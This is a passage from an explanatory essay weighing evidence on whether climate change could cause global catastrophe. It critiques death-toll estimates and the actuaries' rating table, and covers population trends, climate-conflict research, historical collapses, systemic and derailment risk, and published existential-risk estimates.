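2. Poverty, through hunger and preventable disease, now kills about 10 million people a year.
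3. It is "reasonable to assume" that 2 °C of warming will double that rate for a century, which adds a billion deaths.
4. A trillion tonnes divided by a billion deaths is 1,000 tonnes per death.

The first step is well supported, but the third determines the answer, and no data or model supports the doubling. Parncutt acknowledges this, calling the result an order-of-magnitude estimate and giving a likely range of 300 million to 3 billion deaths over one or two centuries. Parncutt argues that studies of single causes are reliable but miss what matters, because they leave out wars, ecological collapse and the way one disaster leads to another. That criticism is fair, since leaving out a cause of death amounts to counting its deaths as zero. But it shows only that modelled totals, such as 83 million, may be too low, and doesn't support a billion over any other higher figure.

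*Quantifying Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions in Human Deaths to Guide Energy Policy* (Pearce and Parncutt, 2023) offered three pieces of supporting evidence. One was the philosopher John Nolt's calculation that an average American's emissions cause one or two people to suffer or die, but Nolt, like Pearce and Parncutt, started from an assumed number of victims. Another was based on the human climate niche, the range of climates in which most people have historically lived. About 2 billion people would be outside the niche at 2 °C of warming, and Pearce and Parncutt assumed that half of them would die of it, although people can survive outside the niche.

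The third piece of evidence was Bressler's rate of one death per 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide. One death per 1,000 tonnes of carbon is close to this, since it equals one per 3,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. But the totals differ greatly. Multiplying Bressler's rate by the trillion tonnes of carbon that cause 2 °C gives about 830 million deaths, whereas Bressler's own total for 2.4 °C is 9 million. The multiplication applies to every tonne a rate calculated for one extra tonne on the way to 4.1 °C. Pearce and Parncutt also wrongly stated that Bressler had counted only deaths at wet-bulb temperatures above 35 °C.

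A press release from Western University (2023) quoted Pearce calling the rule a "scientific consensus". The paper later appeared in 180 media reports in 18 languages, according to the University of Graz.

### The actuaries' table

Larger numbers still come from a report by the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, a British professional body, and the University of Exeter. Trust, Saye and colleagues (2025), in *Planetary Solvency*, proposed that governments track climate risk as insurers track the risk of going bankrupt. An appendix contains a table for rating how bad an outcome is:

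| Rating | Loss of world output | Deaths | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 50% or more | over 4 billion | 3 °C or more by 2050 |
| Catastrophic | 25% or more | over 2 billion | 2 °C or more by 2050 |
| Decimation | 10% or more | over 800 million | limited to 2 °C by 2050 |
| Severe | 5% or more | over 400 million | limited to 1.5 °C by 2050, after an overshoot |
| Limited | 1% or more | over 80 million | below 1.5 °C by 2050 |

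Each column of the table is a separate scale, so the top row does not mean that 3 °C of warming would kill 4 billion people. A note beneath the table calls it a method for ranking impacts, "not a prediction or central scenario". Trust and colleagues rate today's warming as severe but today's deaths as limited, whereas the two ratings would match if each row were a forecast. They did not assess future deaths, because they found very little research to draw on.

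David Armstrong McKay, who studies tipping points, and Spratt both take the worst-case view seriously, and both have tried to find the source of the report's death estimates. When Armstrong McKay asked one of the report's authors, the author agreed that the estimates were not based on any specific scientific analysis (climatetippingpoints.info, *Fact-Check*, 2026). The author described them as a hypothetical worst case, to be replaced when better studies exist. Spratt heard that the estimates came from Kemp and colleagues' *Climate Endgame*, but Kemp replied that the paper does not forecast deaths. Spratt suspects that the actuaries copied the percentages for lost output into the column for deaths.

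Both explanations may be partly right. Trust and colleagues say they adapted their scale from *Climate Endgame*, and the 10% and 25% rows match that paper's definitions of decimation and catastrophe. Those definitions specify how many deaths would count as a catastrophe, but not how much warming would cause them. Copying from the output column would be a poor method in any case because, as Spratt points out, American output fell by 30% between 1929 and 1933 without a rise in the death rate.

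The numbers are also implausible. Spratt expects warming to reach 2 °C around 2040, so 2 billion deaths by then would mean about 130 million a year, compared with about 62 million deaths a year from all causes now. To reach 3 °C by 2050, the planet would have to warm more than twice as fast as it does now. Campaigners and newspapers have nevertheless presented the table as a prediction.

Spratt does not dismiss billions of deaths as a worst case for 3 °C, particularly if the toll includes deaths over the centuries that the sea would keep rising. Some senior climate scientists have made similar guesses. Johan Rockström, for example, has said it is hard to see how a planet 4 °C warmer could support eight billion people "or maybe even half of that". Armstrong McKay notes that such remarks are expert judgements about how many people the Earth could feed and house, rather than estimates derived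 from data on deaths.

### The totals next to the thresholds

The next table gives each estimate as a share of today's 8.3 billion people.

| Estimate | Warming and period | Deaths | Share of people today | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | 2030 to 2050 | 5 million | 0.06% | Modelled |
| Bressler | 2.4 °C, 2020 to 2100 | 9 million | 0.1% | Modelled |
| Bressler | 4.1 °C, 2020 to 2100 | 83 million | 1% | Modelled |
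| Carleton and colleagues | RCP8.5, the year 2100 | about 7 million a year | 0.07% a year (of 10 billion) | Modelled |
| Parncutt | 2 °C, one to two centuries | 1 billion (0.3 to 3 billion) | 12% (4 to 36%) | Assumed |
| Trust and colleagues | No link to a temperature intended | over 2 billion, over 4 billion | 24%, 48% | Rating thresholds |

Every figure above the 10% threshold is an assumption or a label, and the highest modelled total is about a tenth of what global decimation would require. Even a billion deaths over a century might not shrink the population, because they would average 10 million a year and births now exceed deaths by about 70 million a year. A loss that slow would probably not meet Kemp and colleagues' thresholds either.

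This is strong evidence that heat and disease alone won't cause a global catastrophe. It is much weaker evidence about climate change as a whole, because the models leave out war and simultaneous crop failures in several major grain regions, which are the most likely ways for hundreds of millions of people to die in a short time. For deaths to reach 10% of the world's population at 4.1 °C of warming, those causes would have to kill about nine times as many people as Bressler's total for the rest of the century. Nobody has a credible model showing that they would or that they wouldn't.

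### How many people there will be

Birth rates will probably affect the world's population far more than deaths from climate change will. Women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990, according to a summary of the UN's 2024 projections by the policy institute IISD. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. The UN expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier (United Nations, *World Population Prospects 2024*).

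The Medium scenario for the new climate models is similar, with population peaking at 10.1 billion around 2080 and falling to 9.9 billion in 2100. Hausfather notes that the 2100 figure is a billion higher than in the previous version of the same storyline. Population could peak earlier, at 8.9 billion by 2053, according to an analysis published by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie in July 2026 (*Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand*).

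Population responds slowly to births in both directions. It is still growing, although fertility is close to replacement, because the large generations born in recent decades are now having children of their own. Once those generations age, the decline can be fast:

next generation ≈ this generation × (children per woman ÷ 2.1)

At 1.5 children per woman, each generation is about 29% smaller than the one before. A generation is roughly thirty years, so a world with that birth rate would eventually lose a quarter of its people every few decades, even without a disaster.

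### Whether fewer people would mean less warming

UN officials have said that a lower and earlier peak offers hope for less pressure on the environment, as EcoWatch reported. The reasoning seems hard to fault, since total emissions are the number of people multiplied by what each of them emits. The trouble is timing. Suppose that births fall enough to leave the world with a billion fewer people in 2100 than it would otherwise have had, about 10%. The gap starts at zero and widens gradually, so the average reduction over the century is about 5%. The Medium scenario emits 2,814 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100, and each 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45 °C:

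0.05 × 2,814 × 0.45 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.06 °C

Even three billion fewer people would reduce warming by only about 0.2 °C. The real effect is probably smaller, because birth rates have the most room to fall in countries where people emit least. By Bressler's figures, the average American emits as much over a lifetime as 42 Nigerians.

In a 2025 working paper, Mark Budolfson, Michael Geruso and colleagues used a full climate-economy model to compare a future in which the population peaks and then shrinks with one in which it keeps growing for two more centuries. By 2200 the two populations differ by billions of people, but temperatures differ by less than 0.1 °C. The temperature difference is small because each person emits much less by the time the populations differ greatly in size, even under pessimistic assumptions about climate policy.

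In earlier work that found a larger effect, Brian O'Neill and colleagues calculated in 2010 that slower population growth could provide 16 to 29% of the emissions cuts needed by 2050 to avoid dangerous warming. But their calculation covered forty years of high emissions per person, and sixteen of those years have passed. Most of the people who will be adults in 2050 have already been born. If clean energy spreads much more slowly than Budolfson and colleagues assume, population will matter more, though still mainly in the next century.

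A smaller population would reduce the harm from each degree of warming more than it would reduce warming itself. At 2.7 °C of warming, for example, far fewer people would live in extreme heat if the population had not grown. Similarly, if crop yields grew at half their historical pace and warming cut them by 24%, the harvest would be almost exactly enough to give 8.9 billion people today's diet, but far too small for 10.3 billion.

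### Whether older societies adapt less well

Low birth rates also make societies older. In September 2026, US Census Bureau figures showed older people outnumbering young children worldwide for the first time, according to International Business Times' *Older People Surpass The Young In The World For The First Time* (2026). Older people are more likely to die in hot weather. Their pensions and care also compete with sea walls and new power lines for the taxes of a shrinking workforce. A town that has lost half its residents still has to maintain all its flood defences.

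Budolfson and colleagues also argue that a world with fewer people grows richer more slowly, because growth depends on new ideas and there are fewer people to come up with them. They judge this loss to be substantial and the climate benefit of a smaller population to be close to zero. But the size of the loss is uncertain, because the number of inventors depends on education as well as population. A country that halves its birth rate and sends every child to a good school may end up with more scientists than before.

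Japan is the best test so far of whether a country with an ageing, shrinking population can cope with extreme weather. Its population has been falling for more than fifteen years and nearly three in ten of its people are over 65, yet it remains among the countries best prepared for floods and typhoons. But Japan is rich, and it built much of that protection while its population was still growing. Thailand and China are ageing at much lower incomes, and India will follow. Nigeria and Niger, by contrast, need to build schools, homes and water supplies for rapidly growing populations in some of the world's most dangerous heat, and fewer births would make that easier.

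Ageing therefore makes adaptation more expensive, but there is little sign that it causes societies to collapse. It also happens slowly enough to plan for. The main concern is old, poor populations in hot countries, which will become common only in the second half of the century, when warming will also be greater.

### Whether climate change lowers birth rates

There is good evidence that heat slightly reduces births in the short term. Alan Barreca, Olivier Deschênes and Melanie Guldi (2018) compared American birth records from 1931 to 2010 with the weather. A day with an average temperature above 27 °C reduced births by about 0.4% in a single month eight to ten months later, and some of the missing births came in the following months. Thirty more such days a year would lower yearly births by about 1%, not counting that rebound. Air conditioning weakened the effect.

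Over longer periods, climate change could even raise birth rates in poor countries. Gregory Casey and colleagues (2019) modelled economies near the equator in which warming makes food scarcer and more expensive. More people then work in farming and schooling raises earnings less, so parents have more children and educate each one less. This result comes from a model rather than from observation, but it fits the general pattern that birth rates fall as education and incomes rise.

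Fear of climate change affects what people say about having children. In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and 39% said climate change made them hesitant to have children. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 26% of childless Americans under 50 who did not expect to have children gave the environment as a major reason, while more than twice as many said they just didn't want any.

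People's intentions at age 20 poorly predict how many children they will have by 40, and no study has shown that climate anxiety has lowered a country's birth rate. Birth rates were falling in most of the world well before many people had heard of global warming. They have fallen furthest in South Korea, to about 0.7 children per woman in 2023, and young Koreans mostly blame long working hours and the cost of housing and education.

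## War, state failure and chains of crises

Modelled deaths from heat, disease and undernutrition fall far short of a global catastrophe, so anyone who holds the worst-case view has to explain what would cause the other deaths. The most serious answer is that people's responses to stress would cause them. On this view, heat and drought would not end civilisation by themselves, but climate change would put more governments under pressure to hoard grain, default on their debts, shoot protesters and go to war, and those actions might end it.

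Kemp and colleagues call such a chain a *risk cascade*, in which one harm sets off others in other places or systems. They draw it as a diagram of loops, where some links amplify a shock and others dampen it. One possible cascade would run as follows:

1. Drought and heat ruin the harvest in several major grain regions in the same year.
2. Food prices jump, and exporting countries ban exports.
3. Poor importing countries spend their reserves on bread subsidies while their tax revenue falls.
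4. The money runs out, people riot, and one or two governments fall or face armed rebellion.
5. Refugees and weapons cross borders, and outside powers back opposing sides.
6. Those powers stop cooperating on food reserves, debt relief and emissions.
7. The next drought arrives when granaries are empty, debts are higher and fewer governments are able or willing to help.

Each step resembles something that has happened before. What has never happened is the whole sequence on a global scale.

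### How far one cascade got

A heatwave in the summer of 2010 cut Russia's grain harvest by about a third. The government banned grain exports in August, and the world price of wheat roughly doubled by early 2011. That winter, protests spread from Tunisia across the Arab world, which imports more wheat than any other region. Four rulers lost power, and Libya, Syria and Yemen fell into civil wars that drew in foreign armies.

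The link between the second and fourth steps is weak, even though these events appear to follow the first five in order. Tunisians and Egyptians were protesting mainly about jobs, corruption and police brutality, and Egypt subsidised bread throughout. Algeria, Morocco and Jordan also depended on imported grain, and their governments survived by raising subsidies or wages and promising reforms. The cascade also stopped before any major exporter or world power came close to collapse. Russia lifted its export ban the following summer after a better harvest.

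A chain with many links is very sensitive to how strong each one is. Suppose that each of the six links between the seven steps has the same chance, p, of following from the step before:

chance of the whole chain = p × p × p × p × p × p = p⁶

The last column of the table gives the chance that the chain runs to the end at least once if ten separate shocks start it within a century.

| Chance of each link | Whole chain, after one shock | At least once in ten shocks |
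|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.006% | 0.06% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 15% |
| 80% | 26% | 95% |

These numbers are only illustrations, but they show why intelligent people can disagree so widely about the same cascade. Someone who thinks each link is unlikely can dismiss the whole chain, while someone who thinks each is more likely than not should be very frightened. The evidence on individual links therefore matters a great deal. The calculation also assumes that the ten shocks are independent, although the seventh step makes every link stronger the next time.

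### Climate and civil war

Researchers have studied the link from climate to civil war more than any other, and for years disagreed about whether it existed. In *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019) questioned 11 of the most experienced and cited scholars on the subject, including some who had published opposing conclusions. Each expert gave a six- to eight-hour interview, and the group then met for two days. The study covered only organised armed conflict within countries.

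The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of such conflict over the past century. Of 16 causes of conflict, they ranked poverty, weak government, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence as the most influential. They ranked climate low and were less certain about its influence than about that of any other cause.

On average, the surveyed experts thought that climate had substantially raised the risk in about 5% of conflicts so far. They put the probability of a substantial increase in risk at 13% with 2 °C of warming and 26% with 4 °C, though individual answers for 4 °C ranged from 10% to 50%. The 26% is the chance of a severe and widespread effect on conflict if societies as developed as today's faced that climate. It is not a forecast that climate change will cause a quarter of all future wars.

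In *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, Hulme objects that the study is unclear about whether it attributes conflict to climate or to climate change. The 3 to 20% includes the effects of natural droughts and El Niño years, so human-caused warming accounts for only part of it.

Statistical studies suggest a modest effect too. *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict*, a 2024 survey by Burke, Ferguson and colleagues, combines the results of 80 studies and confirms that extreme climate goes with more violence between groups, though the average effect is smaller than in the same researchers' earlier work. Three of them, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, report in *Climate change and conflict* that the warming expected by 2050 would increase group conflict by 4.9 to 9.8%. This increase is relative, so a 10% chance of conflict in a given year would rise to 11%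 at most.

Climate change could make conflict more likely in several ways. A farmer whose crop has failed loses less by joining a rebel group that pays. People may blame the government, especially if it helps one ethnic group and neglects another. A government short of money also finds it harder to buy off or defeat its opponents. According to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Climate and Conflict* (2025), such pressures don't inevitably lead to violence, and the outcome depends on a country's economy and politics. Scarcity can even reduce fighting, as Mach and colleagues point out, because people who spend all day looking for food and water have less time for war.

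If poverty connects drought to violence, protecting incomes should weaken the connection, and Burke and colleagues review evidence that it does. In India, bad monsoons had less effect on fighting between Maoist rebels and the state after the government began guaranteeing paid work to rural households. In Indonesia, rainfall had less effect on violence where farmers had irrigation. In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, herders and farmers fought less over grazing land during droughts in countries where herders had more power in the national government. These results support the gradual-disruption view because they show that governments can make drought less likely to lead to violence. However, a cash programme in Mexico that had reduced the effect of heat on murders stopped doing so within five years.

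Nearly all this research compares hotter or drier years with ordinary ones. The IGC, a research centre for economic development, warns that it is "a big leap" to assume people will respond to decades of warming as they do to one hot year. They might adapt, or repeated shocks might use up their savings. Averaging over all hot or dry years may also understate the effect of the worst ones. According to *Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood of War* in Inside Climate News, a study of the years 1950 to 2023 by Tyler Bagwell and colleagues found that the risk of conflict rises especially when drought passes critical thresholds in vulnerable regions.

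Civil war can also trap a country in poverty. A typical civil war shrinks the economy by 15%, and poor countries are more likely to fall back into war. VoxDev's *Climate-conflict poverty traps* (2025) describes projections in which warming strengthens this cycle in Africa. That would be a disaster for the countries involved, but the world had around 60 armed conflicts involving states in 2024, more than in any year since 1946, and the global economy kept growing. Civil wars would have to spread or draw in much stronger states to threaten civilisation.

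### The dispute over Syria

Syria is the most frequently cited case. In 2015 Colin Kelley and colleagues proposed a causal chain from human-caused warming to the drought of 2007 to 2010, the worst in the country's instrumental record. Harvests failed in the north-east, as many as 1.5 million people moved to the edges of cities already crowded with Iraqi refugees, and the uprising began in 2011.

In 2017, Jan Selby, Hulme and colleagues challenged every link in this chain. They argued the evidence for a human influence on the drought was unclear. They thought 40,000 to 60,000 families, perhaps 300,000 people, had left because of the drought, and that cuts to fuel and fertiliser subsidies in 2008 and 2009 had also driven farmers off the land. They found no good evidence that these migrants had played an important part in the early protests. The protests began in Daraa, in the south, after police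 arrested and tortured boys for writing anti-government graffiti.

Kelley and colleagues replied that they had never called climate the only cause, and that a drought can contribute to a war without appearing in the protesters' slogans. That is true, but it makes the claim hard to test. The drought also affected parts of Iraq, Turkey and Jordan without starting a similar uprising. Syria differed mainly in how its government had treated farmers before the protests and how it treated protesters afterwards. The drought probably worsened an already bad situation, but nobody can say whether the war would have happened without it.

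### War between great powers

A war between nuclear-armed states could kill billions of people within a few years, mostly through famine. Such a war is the clearest route from climate change to a global catastrophe, but also the one with the least evidence. Great powers have hardly fought each other directly since 1945, apart from China and the United States in Korea, so researchers cannot compare hot years with cool ones as they do for civil wars. Mach and colleagues excluded wars between countries from their study.

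The cyclone that struck East Pakistan in November 1970 is one of the few cases in which a weather disaster contributed to a war between states. It killed at least 300,000 people, and the slow response of the government in West Pakistan enraged the survivors. A Bengali nationalist party won the election a few weeks later, the army refused to let it govern, and the crackdown that followed sent about ten million refugees into India. India and Pakistan went to war in December 1971, thirteen months after the cyclone, and East Pakistan became independent as Bangladesh. During the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both sent warships to the Bay of Bengal. The cyclone helped to break up Pakistan, but it was only one cause among several, since Bengalis had been angry about their treatment for twenty years and the party would probably have won anyway.

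Russian, American, Turkish and Iranian forces all operated in Syria. Turkey shot down a Russian jet in 2015, and American forces killed many Russian mercenaries in 2018, but neither incident led to a wider war. States with nuclear weapons have strong reasons to keep such clashes from escalating, although past near misses are weak evidence that they always will.

Shared rivers are another possible cause of war. Aaron Wolf and colleagues counted 1,831 interactions between countries over shared water between 1948 and 1999. About two thirds were cooperative, and none was a declaration of war over water. The Indus Waters Treaty, which divides six rivers between India and Pakistan, survived three wars. India suspended it in April 2025, after gunmen killed tourists in Kashmir. The political conflict caused this water dispute, but a water shortage would now make the conflict more dangerous, and both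 countries have nuclear weapons.

Kemp and colleagues also raise the possibility of "warm wars" between technologically advanced powers over climate damage, the right to emit carbon dioxide, or attempts to cool the planet. If one country sprayed reflective particles into the upper atmosphere and another's monsoon failed the next year, the second might blame the first, rightly or wrongly. Such a war is plausible but entirely speculative. The disputes most likely to start a war between great powers today, such as those over Taiwan and Ukraine, have little to do with the climate. People who take the worst-case view seriously can accept this and still worry, because even a small increase in the chance of nuclear war would matter more than a large increase in civil wars.

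### Societies that fell during droughts

Some earlier chains of crises lasted longer than recent ones. Between about 750 and 950, the Classic Maya abandoned dozens of cities in the southern lowlands of what are now Guatemala, Belize and southern Mexico. Kings stopped putting up dated monuments, and the region's population fell by well over half. Chemical traces in lake mud suggest that rainfall dropped by about half during the driest periods. In 2025 Daniel James and colleagues used a stalagmite from a Yucatán cave to identify eight droughts of three years or more between 871 and 1021. The longest lasted 13 years. The lowland Maya relied on stored rainwater, and their kings claimed they could bring rain, so a long drought could have destroyed a ruler's authority as well as the crops.

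The timing of the droughts only partly fits, because some southern cities had fallen in wars before the worst of them. Chichén Itzá, in the drier north, became one of the largest Maya cities while the south was emptying, though it declined later. Maya society changed and moved, and several million people speak Mayan languages today. The southern cities did collapse by Kemp and colleagues' definition, because the loss was large and lasting.

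The Late Bronze Age collapse, around 1200 BC, is closer to what people fear now because it brought down several connected states. Within a few decades, the Hittite empire in Anatolia disappeared, the palaces of Mycenaean Greece burned, and raiders destroyed the trading city of Ugarit on the Syrian coast. Greeks stopped writing for about four hundred years. In 2023, Sturt Manning and colleagues used the rings of ancient juniper trees to identify three extremely dry years in a row in central Anatolia, from about 1198 to 1196 BC. The Hittites abandoned their capital around that time. They had stored enough grain for one bad year, perhaps two, and they wrote letters asking for emergency shipments from abroad.

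Invasion, rebellion and earthquakes probably contributed as well, and the archaeologist Eric Cline argues that no single cause would have been enough. Bronze required copper and tin from distant places, so when some states fell, the others lost customers and supplies. But even this collapse was incomplete. Egypt survived, though weakened, and the Phoenician ports on the coast of Lebanon prospered once their larger rivals had gone.

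In 2021 Dagomar Degroot and colleagues argued in *Nature* that research on past climates is biased towards cases of collapse. Scholars tend to look for a drought near the date of a collapse, often using climate records from elsewhere, and few look for societies that went through a drought without collapsing. Degroot and colleagues describe five ways people coped: they took advantage of new opportunities, relied on several sources of food and fuel, drew on trade and empire, reformed their institutions, or moved. Degroot's work on the Dutch Republic shows that its golden age came during some of the coldest decades of the past thousand years. Dutch merchants made large profits by storing Baltic grain and selling it to countries where harvests had failed.

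This is a strong objection to using a list of collapses as evidence that collapse is likely. But it gives only limited reassurance about the future, because the natural changes these societies survived moved the global average temperature by only a few tenths of a degree. The Maya and Hittite cases, in contrast, may overstate the danger to modern societies, because most of their people farmed without irrigation or modern science, and neither society could import millions of tonnes of grain from another continent. Kemp and colleagues themselves advise caution about drawing lessons from premodern societies, and suggest studying how the same hazard affects societies that differ in wealth, inequality and government.

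### Whether trade absorbs shocks or spreads them

The Bronze Age states suffered partly because they depended on one another, and modern states depend on one another far more. *Systemic risk* is the possibility that failures in separate parts of a system spread until the whole system fails. The financial crisis of 2008 is the standard modern example. Losses on American home loans bankrupted a few institutions, and banks then stopped lending to nearly all the others because they could not tell which were about to fail.

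Connections within a system can protect it from smaller shocks but spread the damage from larger ones. Suppose ten countries each hold reserves that can cover a loss of 10, and they share all losses equally. If one country loses 50, each covers 5 and none runs short, whereas that country would have been ruined on its own. If it loses 150, each has to cover 15 and all ten run short, whereas only one would have without sharing. In 2015 the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues proved a version of this result for networks of banks.

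So far, most weather disasters have been small shocks in this sense. Floods in Thailand in 2011 stopped factories that made around 40% of the world's hard disk drives, and prices roughly doubled, but manufacturers recovered within about a year. Grain trade has also absorbed shocks, including three at once in 2026. No one knows how large a shock would have to be for trade to spread a food crisis instead of absorbing it. Export bans lower that threshold because they cut off supplies when importers most need them.

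Kemp and colleagues think that a global failure would probably begin in one region and spread upwards, which would give other countries some time to respond. In 2008 governments used that time to rescue their banks within a few weeks, at enormous cost. A food shortage would be harder to fix that quickly, because governments can't create wheat the way central banks create money.

### Recovering in a hotter world

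Climate change also adds to latent risk, which stays dormant until something else goes wrong. After a nuclear war or a pandemic far worse than COVID-19, climate change might cause a harvest to fail while ports are closed, fertiliser factories have stopped and nobody has seed to spare. This might kill many people who would have survived either disaster alone.

Two crises overlapped on a mild scale in May 2020, when Cyclone Amphan struck India and Bangladesh during the first wave of COVID-19. Bangladesh had to move more than two million people into shelters while trying to keep them apart, so it opened thousands more buildings. About 130 people died in the two countries. This shows how much preparation can do, but both governments were still functioning. A worse pandemic might have left too few healthy people to run the shelters.

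Attempts to cool the planet with reflective particles in the upper atmosphere could create a much larger latent risk. The particles fall out within a year or two, so someone has to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic stopped the replacement flights after several decades, most of the warming the particles had masked would arrive within about a decade. Kemp and colleagues consider this *termination shock* the technique's largest danger. Survivors of the first disaster would face some of the fastest warming in human history.

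Without such a project, it is less clear how much warming would hinder recovery. A nuclear war could fill the upper atmosphere with soot and cool the planet by several degrees for some years. The first famines would then come from cold and darkness, and existing warming might slightly reduce them. A billion survivors would need far less land than eight billion people do, and could settle where the climate still suited their crops. But once the soot cleared, they would have to farm in a climate their old knowledge did not fit, probably with little machinery or fertiliser. Moderate warming would make recovery harder, but probably not impossible.

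### Derailment risk

The last two steps of the cascade make the danger grow with each shock. Laybourn, Evans and Dyke (2023), in *Derailment risk*, use that term for the danger that the effects of climate change will weaken people's ability to deal with its causes. A society has a limited amount of money, labour and political attention. The more of these it uses to repair flood damage and cope with food crises, the less it has left for replacing power stations.

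Dyke, Laybourn and colleagues developed the idea in a 2026 paper and connected it to the Hothouse Earth argument. They describe two opposing feedback loops. In the stabilising loop, climate damage alarms people and they cut emissions faster. In the reinforcing loop, damage leaves governments with less money for cutting emissions, so the damage gets worse. If the reinforcing loop became stronger, feedback between society and the climate could lead to a much hotter state. In *The worse climate change gets, the harder it becomes to stop it*, Dyke (2026) sees early signs of this.

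One chain of crises is a debt "doom loop". A storm destroys roads and crops, so a poor country has to borrow. Lenders charge it higher interest because it is exposed to more storms, and the interest uses up money that would have paid for sea walls or solar panels. In 2004, Hurricane Ivan did damage in Grenada worth about twice the country's yearly output, and the government soon defaulted. It later persuaded lenders to accept a clause that lets it postpone payments after a hurricane, and it used the clause when Hurricane Beryl struck in 2024. Wider use of such clauses would weaken the loop at little cost.

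The other sign is political. After floods killed more than 200 people around Valencia in 2024, the far-right party Vox, which opposes climate policy, gained support by arguing that "ideological" environmental policies had made people more vulnerable. Spaniards had other reasons to turn to Vox, including anger over housing and immigration, so it is hard to know how much the floods mattered. In Switzerland, by contrast, Leonardo Baccini and Lucas Leemann found in 2021 that places recently hit by floods gave more support to climate measures in referendums.

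It is therefore uncertain which loop is stronger. In their 2023 diagram, Laybourn and colleagues put a question mark on the link between climate damage and political support because they couldn't find enough research to judge its overall effect. Spaiser, Juhola and Constantino (2024), in *Negative social tipping dynamics resulting from and reinforcing Earth system destabilization*, also note that harmful social changes of this kind have received relatively little attention. For now, derailment is a well-argued hypothesis, and no one has measured its rate.

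Europe's response to the 2022 gas crisis gives some reason to doubt the pessimistic version. When Russia cut gas supplies, governments reopened coal plants and spent hundreds of billions of euros to lower energy bills, which looked like derailment. But expensive gas also led people to install solar panels and heat pumps much faster, and the European Union's emissions kept falling. Once clean energy is cheaper, a government in crisis may build it even if it doesn't care about the climate.

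The warming that derailment could cause is also limited, because a collapsed economy would emit much less. The hottest outcome requires societies damaged enough to give up on climate policy but healthy enough to keep burning a great deal of coal and oil for decades. This is close to the divided world of the High scenario, which reaches 3.3 °C of warming by 2100. Dyke argued in a 2025 statement from the University of Exeter that people are wrong to assume the world has ruled out warming above 3 °C. The High scenario supports this, but it gives much less support to warming far above 3 °C.

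### Whether a possible chain is evidence of a real danger

A plausible story that leads from climate change to collapse is not enough to show that climate change threatens civilisation, because almost any problem could start such a story. Antibiotic resistance could lead to a pandemic, then a recession, then a nationalist government and a war. Bad housing policy could also end in war through a similar series of steps. If stories like these were enough, dozens of problems would count as threats to civilisation, and together they would make collapse almost certain. In the 1920s and 1930s, the world was much poorer, and floods and droughts killed several times as many people a year as they do now. The Yangtze floods of 1931 alone may have killed two million. None of these disasters brought down the international system. The Great Depression and the rise of fascism did far more than any weather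 to cause the Second World War.

This objection is good against anyone who describes a cascade and then treats it as likely, but weaker against the claim that the danger is worth taking seriously. If the chance of a climate-driven collapse were 5% a century, any one century would still most likely pass without one, so a record without collapses can't rule out that level of risk. Food, finance and manufacturing are also more tightly connected now than they were in 1931. People who study systemic risk often accept that antibiotic resistance and other problems add to it, and they see no reason why the total has to come from one or two causes.

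Economists' totals usually leave out war and state failure, which in effect counts their cost as zero. Zero is clearly wrong for civil war, since the evidence suggests that climate change will increase it by several per cent by 2050. Nobody has shown that the right number is far from zero for war between great powers, but nuclear war is so destructive that the total depends heavily on whether climate change raises the risk by one in a hundred or one in a million.

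Better research could narrow this range. Kemp and colleagues suggest taking the models that economists built after 2008 to study financial crises and testing them with standard disaster scenarios, such as the loss of two breadbaskets in the same year followed by export bans. Such a test could show which countries would run out of food or money first, and how large a grain reserve or loan would stop the crisis from spreading further. It would be much less useful for predicting whether military leaders in India, Pakistan or China would refrain from attacking.

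## Estimates of the risk and how much a small chance should count

Nobody can measure the chance that climate change will help to start a nuclear war, but a few people have tried to estimate it, along with the chance that heat or hunger will kill everyone. Their estimates range from about 1 in 1,000 to less than 1 in 1,000,000, partly because they judge the evidence differently and partly because they are estimating different things.

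### What the published figures refer to

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000. Existential catastrophe here includes the permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. Ord presents the figure as his best guess and says it could easily be three times too high or too low.

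In *Climate Change & Longtermism*, Halstead built several models of extinction from the direct effects of warming and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000 "over all time", not just this century. Another model covers the indirect risk of existential catastrophe through a war between great powers. The best guess for that risk is about 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 1,000 with pessimistic inputs.

*Climate change*, Hilton's profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts the chance that warming directly causes human extinction below 1 in 1,000,000, because even 13 °C of warming would leave a large area of habitable land. Hilton then guesses that the indirect risk is "at most a few orders of magnitude higher", or something like 1 in 10,000. The direct risk is a weak basis for that estimate, since the chance that warming leads to a nuclear war has little to do with the chance that heat kills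 everyone. Hilton defends the estimate by arguing that each scenario needs many rare things to happen together, but accepts that there may be many such scenarios.

| Source | Event | Period | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from climate change | Next 100 years | Personal judgement | 1 in 1,000 |
| Halstead | Extinction from direct effects | All time | Several models | Hard to get above 1 in 100,000 |
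| Halstead | Existential catastrophe through great-power war | This century | Chain of estimates | 1 in 100,000 (pessimistic: 1 in 1,000) |
| 80,000 Hours | Extinction from direct effects | Not stated | Judgement based on climate research | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 80,000 Hours | Contribution to other existential risks | Not stated | Scaled up from the direct risk | About 1 in 10,000 |

None of these estimates covers a global collapse from which humanity later recovers, although much of the worst-case view is about that kind of collapse, which could be far more likely than a permanent one. 80,000 Hours comes closest, but doesn't give a numerical probability. It thinks that even in the worst 1% of scenarios, climate change is extremely unlikely to cause more than a billion premature deaths, and it admits to having thought less about this question than about extinction.

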